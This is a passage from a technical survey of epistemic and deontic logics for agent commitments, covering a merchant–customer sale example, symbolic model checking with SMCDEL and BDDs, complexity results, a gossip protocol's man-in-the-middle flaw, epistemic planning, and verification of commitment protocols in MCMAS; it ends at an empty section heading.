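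A duty to know is hard to express in standard deontic logic, the usual logic of "ought", because it makes whatever follows from something obligatory obligatory too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* describes a bank robbery that the guard, Jones, ought to know about. If Jones knows that somebody is robbing the bank, then somebody is robbing it, so the logic implies that the bank ought to be robbed. By the same reasoning, if the merchant ought to know that the customer has paid, then the customer ought to have paid, even if the customer never ordered anything.

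If the merchant is instead required to know *whether* the customer has paid, no duty to pay follows, because K_m *paid* ∨ K_m ¬*paid* does not imply *paid*. In the sale, however, a merchant that has received no notice cannot meet this requirement by reading its mail, because an empty inbox is compatible with both Unpaid and Lost. The merchant needs another source, such as the bank.

### Obligations in event models

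*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) connects duties to the event models of dynamic epistemic logic. Its conditional obligation, O_i(φ | ψ), is true at a world w if φ is true at all the best worlds among those that satisfy ψ and that agent i cannot tell apart from w. A fixed list of desirable formulas determines the ranking. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every formula on the list that the other satisfies.

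For the sale, let the list contain only *paid* ↔ *delivered*. The merchant has not decided what to do, so the model needs worlds with and without delivery, and the merchant cannot yet tell them apart. Before a notice comes, the best worlds are the one with both payment and delivery and the one with neither. So O_m(*delivered* | *paid*) is true but O_m(*delivered* | true) is false. Once the notice arrives, only the worlds with payment remain, and O_m(*delivered* | true) becomes true. The general rule, which Grossi and colleagues call epistemic detachment, is:

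O_i(φ | ψ) ∧ K_i ψ → O_i(φ | true)

This logic can express the merchant's obligation before delivery as O_m(*delivered* | true) under the knowledge promise and as *paid* ∧ O_m(*delivered* | *paid*) under the payment promise. The second formula is also true at Lost.

Private events need no extra formal tools. In one example, two players, Fumio and Chiyo, should bet correctly on a coin under a cup. Chiyo looks under the cup and makes sure that the coin lies heads up, while Fumio sees only that Chiyo has looked. Chiyo now has a duty to bet on heads. Fumio has no such duty and does not know about Chiyo's.

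A further condition can also override a duty. For example, perhaps the merchant should deliver if the customer has paid, but not if the customer paid with a stolen card. Singh's monotonicity postulate would rule this out, because it makes any commitment that holds under one condition also hold under every more specific condition.

The drawback is that an overridden duty can vanish. In a third example, Driss has promised a friend to be on time for a party but sees a car accident on the way. The list ranks helping the victims above not helping them, but where there has been an accident, it does not distinguish between keeping the promise and breaking it. Driss is then obliged to help, but no longer to keep his promise. A commitment record would still show that he broke a promise, so the friend could at least expect an apology. The list also stays fixed, so Grossi and colleagues can model how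 news or a change in the facts affects existing duties, but not how a promise creates a new one.

### Promises and commands as updates

Yamada (2007) fills this gap with a logic of commands that copies the design of announcement logic but uses deontic logic where the original uses epistemic logic. Each agent has arrows from a world to the worlds that are acceptable given its duties, and O_i φ is true if φ is true at all of those. A command to agent i to see to it that φ cuts i's arrows to worlds where φ is false. Writing !_i φ for the command, the definition has the same form as Plaza's:

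M, w ⊨ [!_i φ]ψ if and only if M_{!_i φ}, w ⊨ ψ,

where M_{!_i φ} is the model after the cut. In Yamada's example, an employee has three options, p, q and r, and the boss commands p. Afterwards O_a p is true, but all three options are still possible. An announcement deletes worlds, whereas a command leaves them in place, so the employee can still disobey.

If the boss then commands ¬p, the employee has no arrows left and everything becomes obligatory. A deceived merchant's beliefs collapse in the same way when the truth comes out. More detailed operators reduce the problem by recording who owes what to whom. Yamada (2022), in *Completeness of Common sense Term-Sequnce-Deontic-Alethic Logic*, gives this principle for promises:

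∀x ∀y [Promise(x, y, Safe(y))] O(x, y, x) Safe(y)

In words, if x promises y to keep y safe, then x has a commitment to y to do so. The three places after O are for the agent who has the commitment, the agent to whom it is owed, and the agent whose act created it. Yamada needs variables for agents because a propositional language can state the principle only for one named pair at a time.

The merchant's offer fits this pattern with the content *paid* → *delivered*, so O(m, c, m)(*paid* → *delivered*) is true after the offer. But when the customer pays, O(m, c, m) *delivered* does not follow, because the customer may never have paid in some of the acceptable worlds. The logic describes how the offer creates the commitment, but a separate rule is needed to detach it.

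The update also changes the model in the same way at every world, so all the agents know about the new duty. That suits a promise made face to face. If the offer can get lost, the modeller needs an event model with separate events for "the offer arrives" and "nothing arrives", where only the arrival changes what the merchant owes.

### Permission to know and permission to tell

Privacy rules limit what someone may learn. Suppose a parcel contains a watch, a book or a lamp, and the courier must not find out that it is the watch. The merchant tells the courier that it is not the lamp, and the customer mentions that it is not the book. Either message alone would be harmless, but together they reveal that the parcel contains the watch. A list of permitted messages can therefore enforce this rule only if it accounts for what the courier already knows.

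The rule can instead refer to what the courier, d, knows after a message. An announcement φ is acceptable only if [φ]¬K_d *watch* is true. "It is not the book" meets this condition at the start, but not once the courier knows that the parcel does not contain the lamp.

*Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024) develops a dynamic deontic logic that separates permission to know something from permission to share it. If the two messages go to two couriers, each is allowed to know what it has heard, but they are not allowed to tell each other, because then both would know about the watch. A rule that only restricts sharing would still allow a courier to open the parcel and look.

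A permission has no debtor, so a customer who wants someone to hold responsible needs a commitment whose content is ¬K_d *watch*. The merchant could promise that the courier will not find out about the watch before delivery. But it cannot keep this promise on its own if the customer also talks to the courier, so it would need the customer to promise silence in return.

### What the parties have established in public

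*Logical formalization of social commitments* argues that the notion of commitment lacks a clear definition and has no link to what agents believe or intend. It therefore combines a logic of belief, desire and intention with a logic of what is publicly *grounded*, which roughly means openly established between agents, whatever each of them privately thinks.

If the merchant announces that the goods are in stock, that claim becomes grounded even if the merchant believes the shelf is empty. The customer can then hold the merchant to its statement without knowing its beliefs. Someone with access to the merchant's program can also ask whether the merchant believes what it has grounded. A logic with both belief and grounding can therefore express that a statement was insincere, which a commitment record alone cannot.

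Grounding does not solve the problem of the lost notice. If a fact is grounded only when both parties can tell that it is, the argument about the two promises applies again, and no message over the lossy channel can ground the payment. The parties would need a shared log, such as one on a marketplace where both see every payment at the same moment. The payment would then be common knowledge, as it is when one party hands the other cash, and the payment promise would meet both requirements.

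### CTLKC+

CTLK and CTLC both use interpreted systems, so their operators are easy to combine in one language. The result, CTLKC, turned out in 2014 to violate basic intuitions about knowledge and commitment. It keeps the 2012 commitment relation, under which agents are committed to everything they know. The relation also makes C(i, j, K_i φ) ↔ K_i φ valid, because an agent knows the same things at every accessible state. An agent can therefore be committed to knowing something only if it already knows it, so a merchant can never commit to finding out whether a payment has arrived.

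The repaired logic, CTLKC+, changes the accessibility relation, and *Reasoning about group social commitments in multi-agent systems* (Al-Saqqar and Al-Shatnawi, 2020) uses the new version. State w′ is accessible from w if debtor i and creditor j share at least one variable, and every shared variable has the same value for both of them at w′ as it had for i at w. The debtor's other variables may now differ between the two states.

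This removes both consequences. For example, a merchant that knows its shelf is empty is no longer committed to the shelf being empty, provided that the channel can hold the same values in some state where the message has arrived and the shelf is full. The merchant can also commit to finding out something it does not yet know, because its local state may be different once the customer has received the message.

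Under the new relation, however, debtors always know their commitments. Which states are accessible depends only on the debtor's side of the channel, which is part of the debtor's local state, so C(i, j, φ) → K_i C(i, j, φ) is valid. If we express the debt with C, CTLKC+ therefore cannot represent the merchant at Lost, who owes the goods without knowing it.

A more serious problem arises once the creditor has received the message. All the shared variables then have the same value on both sides, so the state is accessible from itself and the content of any commitment that holds there is already true. For example, the content AF *delivered* means that the merchant will eventually deliver. If the customer has received the promise and the commitment holds, delivery is certain. A merchant that might take the money and do nothing therefore has no such commitment to violate.

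CTLKC+ can express requirements about reliable reports, such as K_c C(m, c, φ), which means that the customer knows the merchant is committed to φ. It is a poor choice for the promises that most need checking, which are those an agent might break.

### Groups and probabilities

Al-Saqqar and Al-Shatnawi extend the commitment operator to groups, but they don't include knowledge operators or conditional commitments. A commitment to a *divisible* group is a separate commitment to each member, such as a university's promise to cut every student's fees by 5%. An *indivisible* group counts as a single agent, as when a department promises its graduate students one new laboratory.

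The definition of a commitment to a divisible group combines the members' accessibility relations, so that a state is accessible for the group if it is accessible for at least one member. This works for the commitment itself, which then holds exactly when the debtor is committed to each member, but it works less well for fulfilment. In the accompanying explanation, every member receives the message, but under the definition a group commitment can count as fulfilled when only one member has received it. A modeller who needs every member to have received it can require fulfilment for each member separately.

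A requirement stated with probabilities can be met even over the lossy channel. Suppose each notice has a one in ten chance of getting lost, and the customer sends three. If the losses are independent, the chance that all three get lost is one in a thousand. No finite number of notices makes it certain that the merchant finds out about the payment, but three are enough to meet the requirement that, after payment, it finds out with probability at least 0.99. Independence is a strong assumption, since a single outage could destroy all three notices.

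*Modeling and verifying probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems using knowledge and social commitments* introduces PCTLkc, a logic for requirements of this kind that combines a probabilistic logic of knowledge with a probabilistic logic of commitments. *Model checking agent-based communities against uncertain group commitments and knowledge* (2021) extends the approach to groups of agents. It translates the formulas into ordinary probabilistic temporal logic so that an existing model checker, PRISM, can check them, and applies the method to online shopping and insurance claims. A formula can state the probability that the merchant learns of its debt, but the modeller still has to decide what the merchant owes when it doesn't.

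### Norms that take actions away

A rule can also restrict what agents are able to do. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) starts from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can bring about no matter what the others do. It adds updates that grant an action to agents or revoke it in all states where a given formula is true. A further version, ATEL-D, adds knowledge, so agents can know which actions they have and lack.

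In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient, Bob, and must move in the same direction. One robot can only move left, which takes them to Bob across a warm balcony. Granting this robot the action "right" lets them reach him in one step. Then revoking the other robot's "left" until the tank reaches Bob guarantees that they do not take it onto the balcony first. A designer can ask what a proposed rule would achieve before adopting it.

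Revoking an action makes a breach impossible, so this method cannot express that an agent broke the rule and owes compensation. Every agent must also keep at least one action in each state, so an update that would remove all of an agent's actions in a state removes none of them there. A designer could easily overlook that a rule that is too strict can therefore have no effect.

A rule that restricts an agent's actions can also give the agent information that the real system does not provide. Suppose a designer revokes "deliver" in every state where the customer has not paid. A merchant that knows which actions it has could then find out whether the customer has paid by checking whether it can deliver, even if the payment notice was lost. To avoid this, the rule's condition has to be something the merchant can already observe, such as whether it has received a notice.

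### Requirements over a commitment record

For promises that agents can break, the safest choice is the commitment record from the previous section together with the knowledge operators of CTLK. Formulas can then combine the two:

- AG(*owed* → AF K_m *owed*): whenever the merchant owes the goods, it eventually knows that it does.
- AG(*violated* → K_c *violated*): the customer can always recognise a violation.
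- AG((*violated* ∧ K_m *paid*) → AF *fined*): a merchant that breaks its promise knowing of the payment eventually gets a fine.

In the first formula, K_m *owed* can no longer be true once the merchant delivers or misses the deadline, because *owed* becomes false. A merchant that doesn't learn of the payment before the deadline therefore fails the requirement, as it should, but so does one that happens to deliver without knowing that delivery is owed. A designer who wants to allow the latter case can replace K_m *owed* with K_m *owed* ∨ *delivered*.

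The modeller also has to decide where to store the record. If it is part of the merchant's local state, the merchant can tell Lost from Unpaid, since the record is *detached* at Lost and *conditional* at Unpaid. K_m *owed* is then true at Lost, and the checker reports that the merchant knows about a payment it was never notified of. The official record therefore belongs in the environment's state, where neither party can see it. Each party can keep its own copy, which changes only when that party observes something.

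## Checking what agents know: algorithms, tools and cost

A requirement such as AG(*owed* → AF K_m *owed*) is useful only if a program can work out what the merchant knows. A person can do this for a model with three worlds by following the links, but real systems have far more worlds, and in dynamic epistemic logic each message also produces a new model.

### The direct algorithm

The simplest algorithm works from the innermost subformulas outward, computing the set of worlds where each one is true. K_i φ is true at a world if all of agent i's links from that world lead to worlds where φ is true. For an announcement [φ]ψ, the algorithm deletes the worlds where φ is false and evaluates ψ in the remaining model. For an event [E, e]ψ, it builds the product of the current model and the event model E and evaluates ψ there.

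For example, to check K_c K_m *paid* after the notice arrives, the program builds the three-world product, finds that K_m *paid* is true only at Arrived, and then finds that K_c K_m *paid* is not true in any world.

Announcements never add worlds, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. Products can be much larger than the original model. An event model with two events that are always possible doubles the number of worlds, so 30 such updates turn one world into more than a billion. The chain of receipts grew by only one world per message because its preconditions ruled out nearly all the new world-event pairs.

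Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give an algorithm that keeps the starting world and a list of the events so far, and never stores the product. To evaluate K_i ψ, it goes through the worlds that i cannot tell from the starting world and, for each one, the event sequences that i cannot tell from the actual sequence. For each combination, it checks that every event was possible, then checks ψ, and then reuses the same memory for the next combination. In the sale, it starts from Paid with the event "the notice arrives". The customer cannot rule out "nothing arrives", and after that event the merchant cannot rule out Unpaid, so the algorithm can stop and return "false".

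This saves memory but not necessarily time, since there may be exponentially many combinations. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the input size, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Using the reduction axioms to remove the events first would not help, because the formula can become exponentially longer.

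They also studied satisfiability, the question of whether some model makes a given formula true. This problem is NEXPTIME-complete if the language includes a choice between events, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

| Task | Complexity | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Check a formula with announcements on a model that lists its worlds | polynomial time | If the model fits in memory, the check is usually feasible |
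| Check a formula with event models on such a model | PSPACE-complete | A few private messages are usually manageable, but a long series may not be |
| Find out whether any model satisfies a formula | NEXPTIME-complete | This can reveal that requirements contradict each other, but long ones may be out of reach |

A designer who already has a model needs only the first two. Satisfiability matters earlier, when there are requirements but no system yet.

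### State explosion and the symbolic remedy

A polynomial-time check is of little use if the model is too large to write down. With n yes-or-no facts there can be 2^n worlds, which is 1,024 for ten facts and about 1.1 trillion for 40. Modeling a merchant with 20 independent orders, each Unpaid, Lost or Arrived, takes 3^20 worlds, or about 3.5 billion. This growth is called state explosion. The models in which agents know little tend to be the largest, as Miedema and Gattinger (2023) point out in *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles*.

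The remedy is to store a rule that determines which worlds exist instead of a list of them. Checkers for temporal logic have done this since around 1990. Gattinger (2018), in *New Directions in Model Checking Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, extended the method to announcements and event models and implemented it in a program called SMCDEL. Its basic input, a knowledge structure, has three parts:

- a list of yes-or-no variables
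- a state law, which is a formula without knowledge operators that is true of exactly the possible combinations of values
- for each agent, the variables that the agent observes

An agent cannot tell two states apart if all the variables it observes have the same values in both. The sale has two variables, *paid* and *notice*. Its state law is *notice* → *paid*, since the channel does not forge notices. The customer observes *paid* and the merchant observes *notice*. Three of the four combinations of values satisfy the law. These are the states Unpaid, Lost and Arrived, with the same links as before.

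Every finite Kripke model for knowledge has an equivalent structure of this kind, although it may need extra variables. For instance, if an agent can tell only whether *p* and *q* are both true, no subset of these two variables describes what it observes, so the modeller adds a variable that is true exactly when both are. For beliefs, which can be false, SMCDEL uses a formula that relates two copies of the variables, one for the actual state and one for a state the agent considers possible.

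SMCDEL stores the state law as a binary decision diagram (BDD). Each node of the diagram tests one variable and has one branch for "true" and one for "false", and every path ends in the formula's truth value. The program merges identical parts and leaves out tests that make no difference. The diagram for *notice* → *paid* first tests *notice*. If *notice* is false, the formula is true. Otherwise, the formula has the same value as *paid*. Once the order of the variables is fixed, equivalent formulas have identical diagrams, so comparing two formulas is easy.

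For the merchant with 20 orders, the state law is the conjunction of 20 copies of this formula, one per order. The diagram has two test nodes per order and two end nodes, so it represents 3.5 billion worlds with 42 nodes.

### Translating a knowledge formula by hand

In a knowledge structure, every formula about knowledge has an equivalent without knowledge operators. Write θ for the state law and ‖φ‖ for the translation of φ. The rule for knowledge is:

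‖K_i φ‖ = ∀(variables that i does not observe)(θ → ‖φ‖)

Here ∀p ψ means that ψ is true both when p is true and when p is false. So i knows φ if φ holds whatever the values of the variables i cannot see, as long as the state law allows them. The merchant does not observe *paid*, which gives:

‖K_m *paid*‖ = ∀*paid*((*notice* → *paid*) → *paid*)

= ((*notice* → true) → true) ∧ ((*notice* → false) → false)

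= *notice*

The first half of the conjunction is always true. In the second half, *notice* → false is the same as ¬*notice*, and ¬*notice* → false is the same as *notice*. So the merchant knows of the payment exactly when the notice has arrived.

The program can use this result inside a larger formula. The customer does not observe *notice*, so K_c K_m *paid* becomes ∀*notice*((*notice* → *paid*) → *notice*). When *notice* is false, the outer implication becomes true → false, so the formula is false in every state, which matches the earlier calculations.

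Messages add variables to the structure instead of multiplying a list of worlds. The merchant's receipt adds the precondition *receipt* → K_m *paid* and a variable *receipt*, which the customer observes. SMCDEL translates the precondition to *receipt* → *notice* and adds the translation to the state law. On the new structure, K_c K_m *paid* translates to *receipt*.

These translations are valid only for the structure that produced them. If the channel could forge notices, the state law would allow all four combinations of *paid* and *notice*, and K_m *paid* would translate to "false".

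### How fast SMCDEL is

Gattinger compared SMCDEL with other checkers on a desktop computer with a 3.3 GHz processor and 12 GB of memory. One test was the muddy children puzzle, in which each of n children can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if they are muddy themselves. If all n are muddy, they all know this after n − 1 rounds in which nobody knows their own state. The programs had to find and verify this number of rounds.

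On the muddy children puzzle, DEMO-S5, a checker that lists the worlds, became impractical beyond 12 children, while SMCDEL handled 40 in less than a second. When Gattinger made SMCDEL start from a Kripke model and convert it, most of this advantage disappeared, because the time had gone into building the list of worlds rather than evaluating the formulas.

A second test is closer to protocol verification. Some cryptographers learn that somebody has paid for their dinner, and want to find out whether it was one of them or the US National Security Agency, without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours at a round table secretly flips a coin. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they saw differ, but a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. The number of "different" announcements is odd exactly when a cryptographer paid. A cryptographer who did not pay must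 learn whether one of the others did, without learning which one.

The comparison included MCTK and MCMAS, two symbolic checkers for temporal logics of knowledge. The times are in seconds.

| Cryptographers | SMCDEL, separate announcements | SMCDEL, one combined announcement | MCMAS | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 26.92 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
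| 20 | no result | 0.14 | 3.63 | 0.37 |
| 80 | no result | 0.19 | 465.17 | 37.83 |

The combined announcement makes SMCDEL look faster than it is for this protocol. It reveals only whether the number of "different" announcements is odd or even, whereas the real protocol also reveals who announced what. With separate announcements, SMCDEL was already about 300 times slower than MCTK for 15 cryptographers. Gattinger concludes that the temporal checkers are faster when a model contains a long sequence of events.

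SMCDEL was also slower than DEMO-S5 on a number puzzle in which one person knows the sum of two numbers and another knows their product, taking 1.27 seconds against 0.77. Diagrams for multiplication tend to be large, and the diagram for the state law had 21,258 nodes. Reordering the variables reduced this to 5,273 but did not make the whole run faster.

Miedema and Gattinger tested zero-suppressed decision diagrams on the same three puzzles. A BDD omits variables that make no difference, while a zero-suppressed diagram omits variables that must be false. They also tested three variants of this last rule and found that the right choice can save a significant amount of memory. That choice depends on the model, so it is another setting that users may get wrong.

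### Why symbolic checking can still be slow

The worst-case complexity of symbolic checking was unknown for years, until Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues proved in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (November 2025) that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas with no announcements or events. The same formulas can be checked in polynomial time on models that list their worlds.

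The two results are consistent because they measure running time against different inputs. A program that visits every world once is fast relative to the length of a list of those worlds, but not relative to the size of a diagram that may be exponentially smaller.

The proof uses knowledge operators as quantifiers over the values of variables. Suppose the state law allows every combination of values, agent 1 observes everything except *p*, and agent 2 observes everything except *q*. Then K_1 φ means that φ is true for both values of *p*, and ¬K_2 ¬φ means that φ is true for at least one value of *q*. So K_1 ¬K_2 ¬φ means that for every value of *p* there is a value of *q* that makes φ true. Deciding whether statements with longer alternations of "every" and "some" are true is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem, and knowledge formulas of about the same length can express all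 such statements.

To show that polynomial memory is enough, Behnke and colleagues give an algorithm that never computes the state law after an announcement. It keeps a list of the announcements, goes through the combinations of values one at a time, and checks whether each would have survived. This can take exponential time. SMCDEL instead computes the new diagram after each announcement, which usually makes it fast but can take exponential memory. Their example is the announcement of this formula:

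(p_1 ∧ p_(n+1)) ∨ (p_2 ∧ p_(n+2)) ∨ … ∨ (p_n ∧ p_2n)

If the diagram tests the variables in numerical order, it needs 2^(n+1) nodes, because it has to distinguish every combination of values in the first half of the variables before testing the second half.

The same thing can happen in the sale. The state law for n orders is false exactly when some notice has arrived without a payment, which is the formula (*notice*_1 ∧ ¬*paid*_1) ∨ … ∨ (*notice*_n ∧ ¬*paid*_n). This formula has the same shape as the one above, and negating it only swaps the two end nodes of its diagram, so the law's diagram is the same size. If the diagram tests all the notices before all the payments, 20 orders need about 2.1 million nodes. The 42 nodes calculated earlier are enough only if each notice is next to its own payment. Keeping related variables together is therefore one of the first things to try when a check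 runs out of memory.

Behnke and colleagues also recommend writing a system description directly in symbolic form, because building a Kripke model first can itself take exponential memory. The muddy children test supports this advice.

### A security protocol

Security protocols are a natural use for these logics because their purpose is to control who learns what. Dechesne and Wang, in *Dynamic epistemic verification of security protocols*, analyse a protocol for careful gossip. Charley has heard a secret s and wants to find out whether Alice has it too, without revealing it to her if she does not. The protocol uses a hash function h, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

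1. Charley sends h(s).
2. If Alice has s, she replies with h(h(s), s), which nobody can compute without s. If she does not, she replies with a marker for "no" together with h(s).

The intruder, B, follows the Dolev–Yao model, a standard worst case in which the intruder controls the network. B can intercept any message and send any message it can construct, under any name, but it cannot reverse the hash. B may also take part in the protocol under its own name.

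Dechesne and Wang separate *having* a piece of data from *knowing* a fact. An agent that has h(s) does not thereby have s, even though s determines h(s). This avoids part of the problem that logical omniscience causes in cryptography. They then state two requirements:

- Secrecy: if B does not have s at the start, it does not have it after any sequence of actions.
- Reliable answers: when Charley receives a positive reply from someone, Charley knows that this person has s.

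Secrecy holds because the protocol sends s only inside a hash, and adding a hash to what B already has never lets B derive s. Therefore no run, however long, has a first step at which B obtains s.

The second requirement fails because of a man-in-the-middle attack. Suppose Charley challenges B, who does not have the secret s. B forwards h(s) to Alice as its own challenge. Alice, who has the secret, sends B the positive reply, and B passes it on, so Charley receives a correct answer from B. Dechesne and Wang suggest hashing the name of the intended responder together with the secret, so that B cannot reuse Charley's challenge to question Alice.

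The secrecy proof leaves two risks that matter for gossip. First, an eavesdropper can tell from the form of the reply whether Alice has the secret, since only the negative reply contains the marker. Second, a real intruder with a list of likely secrets could hash each one and compare the results with h(s). The proof does not cover this attack because agents in the model can hash only data they already have, so they cannot guess.

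The modeller also partly chooses what agents observe, and Dechesne and Wang give a rule for this choice. If a requirement says that an agent must know something, the modeller can safely assume that the agent observes less than it really might. If the agent must *not* know something, the modeller can safely assume that it observes more.

They did both proofs by hand because DEMO, the checker they hoped to use, could not yet represent events that change facts. A program that computes updates one at a time could have found the eight-step attack, but it could not have proved secrecy, which must hold for runs of every length.

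A proof assistant can check such general arguments. Leuștean and Macovei (2021), in *DELP*, implemented a dynamic epistemic logic for security protocols in the proof assistant Lean and verified several claims about the Needham–Schroeder authentication protocol. Researchers had certified that protocol as correct using BAN, an earlier logic of belief, before another method revealed a man-in-the-middle attack.

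### Searching for an exchange that works

In epistemic planning, a program searches for an exchange instead of checking one that somebody has proposed. Given a starting model, a set of available events and a goal, it looks for a sequence of events that makes the goal true. If the customer has paid and the goal is K_c K_m *paid*, one plan is for the notice to arrive and then the receipt.

Checking a proposed plan is ordinary model checking, except that the planner must also confirm that every step is possible. A formula [E, e]ψ counts as true when the event e cannot happen, so a plan containing an impossible message would otherwise pass the check for any goal.

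This version of the problem also lets the planner decide that messages arrive, which a real customer cannot do. A plan for the lossy channel needs branches, such as "if no receipt comes, send the notice again".

If the length of the plan is limited, the program can try every plan. Gattinger did this for a card problem in which Anne and Bob hold three cards each and Crow holds one. Anne and Bob want to learn each other's cards by speaking publicly, without Crow learning who holds any of them. Anne names five possible hands, one of which is hers, and Bob then names Crow's card. SMCDEL tested all 46,376 of Anne's possible five-hand announcements in about 160 seconds and found 60 that work.

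If plans can be of any length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that this remains true even if events never change facts and no precondition contains one knowledge operator inside another. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. We are given a set of blocks, each with one string of zeros and ones on top and another on the bottom, and must decide whether we can lay blocks in a row, with repetition, so that the top and bottom rows read the same.

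Achilleos turns each set of blocks into a planning problem. Some events add a block by lengthening two chains of worlds, one for the top row and one for the bottom. Others remove the last symbol from both chains if the symbols match. The planner reaches its goal exactly when it can build two chains and then remove them completely, which is possible only if the rows are the same. The construction relies on updates that can enlarge a model without limit, as the exchange of receipts did.

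Some restrictions make the problem decidable:

- Preconditions and changes to facts do not mention knowledge. The merchant's receipt breaks this rule, because its precondition is K_m *paid*. A modeller can often repair this by letting the notice's arrival set a fact, *notice received*, and using that fact as the precondition.
- There is only one agent, and it knows what it does not know. This is little help for a system of several agents.

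Decidable problems can still take a very long time to solve. If a planner can choose from ten events at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten events, so the order in which it tries them greatly affects its search time.

Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, guided this search with a graph neural network, since a Kripke model is a graph. They searched small problems to a limited depth, recorded how far each model was from the nearest goal, and trained the network to estimate this distance. Their planner then continues from the model with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining.

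They compared it with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before any longer one, on 66 problems not used in training. Each kind of problem had its own network.

| | Learned guidance | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within ten minutes | 59 | 61 |
| Typical number of models expanded | 64 | 242 |
| Typical time | 1.00 seconds | 0.92 seconds |

The typical values are averages over the middle half of the problems that both methods solved. The network cut the number of models by almost three quarters but saved no time, because evaluating the network is slow. Briglia and colleagues expect to reduce this time by evaluating many models at once. Guidance also did not help on some kinds of problem. On one kind, where working plans are rare, the network solved 8 of 12 problems and breadth-first search solved 10.

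A network trained on only two kinds of problem and tested on a wider range helped less. Search guided by it expanded 288 models, compared with 389 for breadth-first search, but took about three times as long. It still solved 64 of 75 problems, slightly more than the 62 solved by the best of the four hand-designed methods in an earlier planner.

The planner computes each update and tests the goal itself, so it cannot accept a bad plan because of the network's mistakes. Those mistakes can still prevent the planner from finding a plan within the time limit, so a failed search is not evidence that no plan exists.

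## Checking commitment protocols before deployment

A protocol that can run for ever needs a checker for temporal logic. MCMAS, a symbolic model checker for interpreted systems, handles CTL and the knowledge operators and stores sets of states as BDDs. A designer who keeps commitments in a record can use MCMAS unchanged, because the record is an ordinary variable. Checking a commitment *operator* requires new algorithms, which CTLC researchers have added to MCMAS in several versions.

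### Describing the agents

Suppose the customer has paid in advance and the merchant promises to deliver. The merchant then either hands the goods to a carrier or refuses. The promise takes one step to reach the customer and never gets lost, since the 2012 version of CTLC we use does not cover lossy channels.

In ISPL, the input language of MCMAS, each agent has variables, actions, a protocol (what it may do in which local state) and an evolution (how its variables change). The merchant looks like this:

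```
Agent Merchant
  Vars:
    promise: {unsent, sent};
    refused: boolean;
  end Vars
  Actions = {offer, deliver, refuse, none};
  Protocol:
    promise=unsent: {offer};
    promise=sent and refused=false: {deliver, refuse};
    Other: {none};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    promise=sent if Action=offer;
    refused=true if Action=refuse and Carrier.Action=wait;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

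The customer has its own copy of *promise*, which changes to *sent* when the merchant delivers or refuses. This shared variable is the channel between them. The carrier waits until the merchant hands over the goods and records the delivery. The rest of the file defines the basic facts, the initial state and the formulas to check. The system can reach four states:

| State | Merchant's local state | Customer's copy of *promise* | Delivered? | Next state |
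|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unsent | unsent | no | Promised |
| Promised | sent | unsent | no | Delivered or Refused |
| Delivered | sent | sent | yes | Delivered |
| Refused | sent, refused | sent | no | Refused |

The merchant does not record its own delivery, because the operator cannot detect fulfilment by a merchant that does. Its protocol therefore still allows it to refuse after delivering, but the condition on the carrier's action prevents the refusal from having any effect. The NetBill code in *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Conditional Commitments and their Applications* (El Kholy, 2016) has the same oddity. The merchant's main local state does not change when it sends the goods, and in that state its protocol still prescribes sending them.

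Writing such a file can take much longer than checking it. El Kholy gave six graduate students, all with experience of model checking, fifteen days to encode a business scenario with 15 reachable states, which took 0.088 seconds to check. One of the students using the older of two interfaces did not finish.

### Writing the properties

Published case studies mostly use five kinds of property. For this model, with C short for C(m, c, *delivered*) and Fu(C) for "C is fulfilled", they could be:

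- Reachability: EF *delivered*. The merchant can deliver.
- Safety: AG ¬(*delivered* ∧ *refused*). The merchant never does both.
- Liveness: AF C. The merchant eventually commits itself, whatever happens.
- Fulfilment: EF Fu(C). The merchant can keep its promise.
- Violation: EF(C ∧ EG ¬Fu(C)). The merchant can make the promise and never keep it.

All five are true at Start, even though this merchant may keep the money and refuse to deliver. The customer needs a different property, AG(C → AF Fu(C)), which means the merchant always keeps its promise eventually. This property is false because it is the negation of the violation property, which is true.

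### The labelling algorithm, step by step

The checker again starts with the innermost subformula. For the commitment operator, the algorithm by Bentahar and colleagues first finds the states where the commitment does *not* hold:

1. Take the states where *delivered* is false: Start, Promised and Refused.
2. Keep those where both sides of the channel have the same value: Start and Refused. Promised drops out because the customer has not received the promise yet, and only states where the message has arrived can be accessible.
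3. Find every state from which the system can reach one of these two with the merchant's local state the same at both ends. (The customer's unshared variables must also match, but here it has none.) Start and Refused qualify because each can reach itself in zero steps. Promised can reach Refused, but the merchant's local state is different there.
4. Take all the other states. C is true at Promised and Delivered.

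For Fu(C), the algorithm starts from these two states and finds the states reachable from them without changing the merchant's local state, which are the same two. It then keeps those where both sides of the channel agree, which leaves only Delivered.

The remaining steps use ordinary CTL. AF Fu(C) is true only at Delivered, since the merchant may refuse at Promised. C holds at Promised, so C → AF Fu(C) is false there. Because Start leads to Promised, AG(C → AF Fu(C)) is false at Start.

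Conditional commitments need only small changes to the algorithm. Step 1 takes the states where the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. For a strong commitment, the algorithm also removes every state that has no accessible state where the antecedent is true.

### Reading the counterexample

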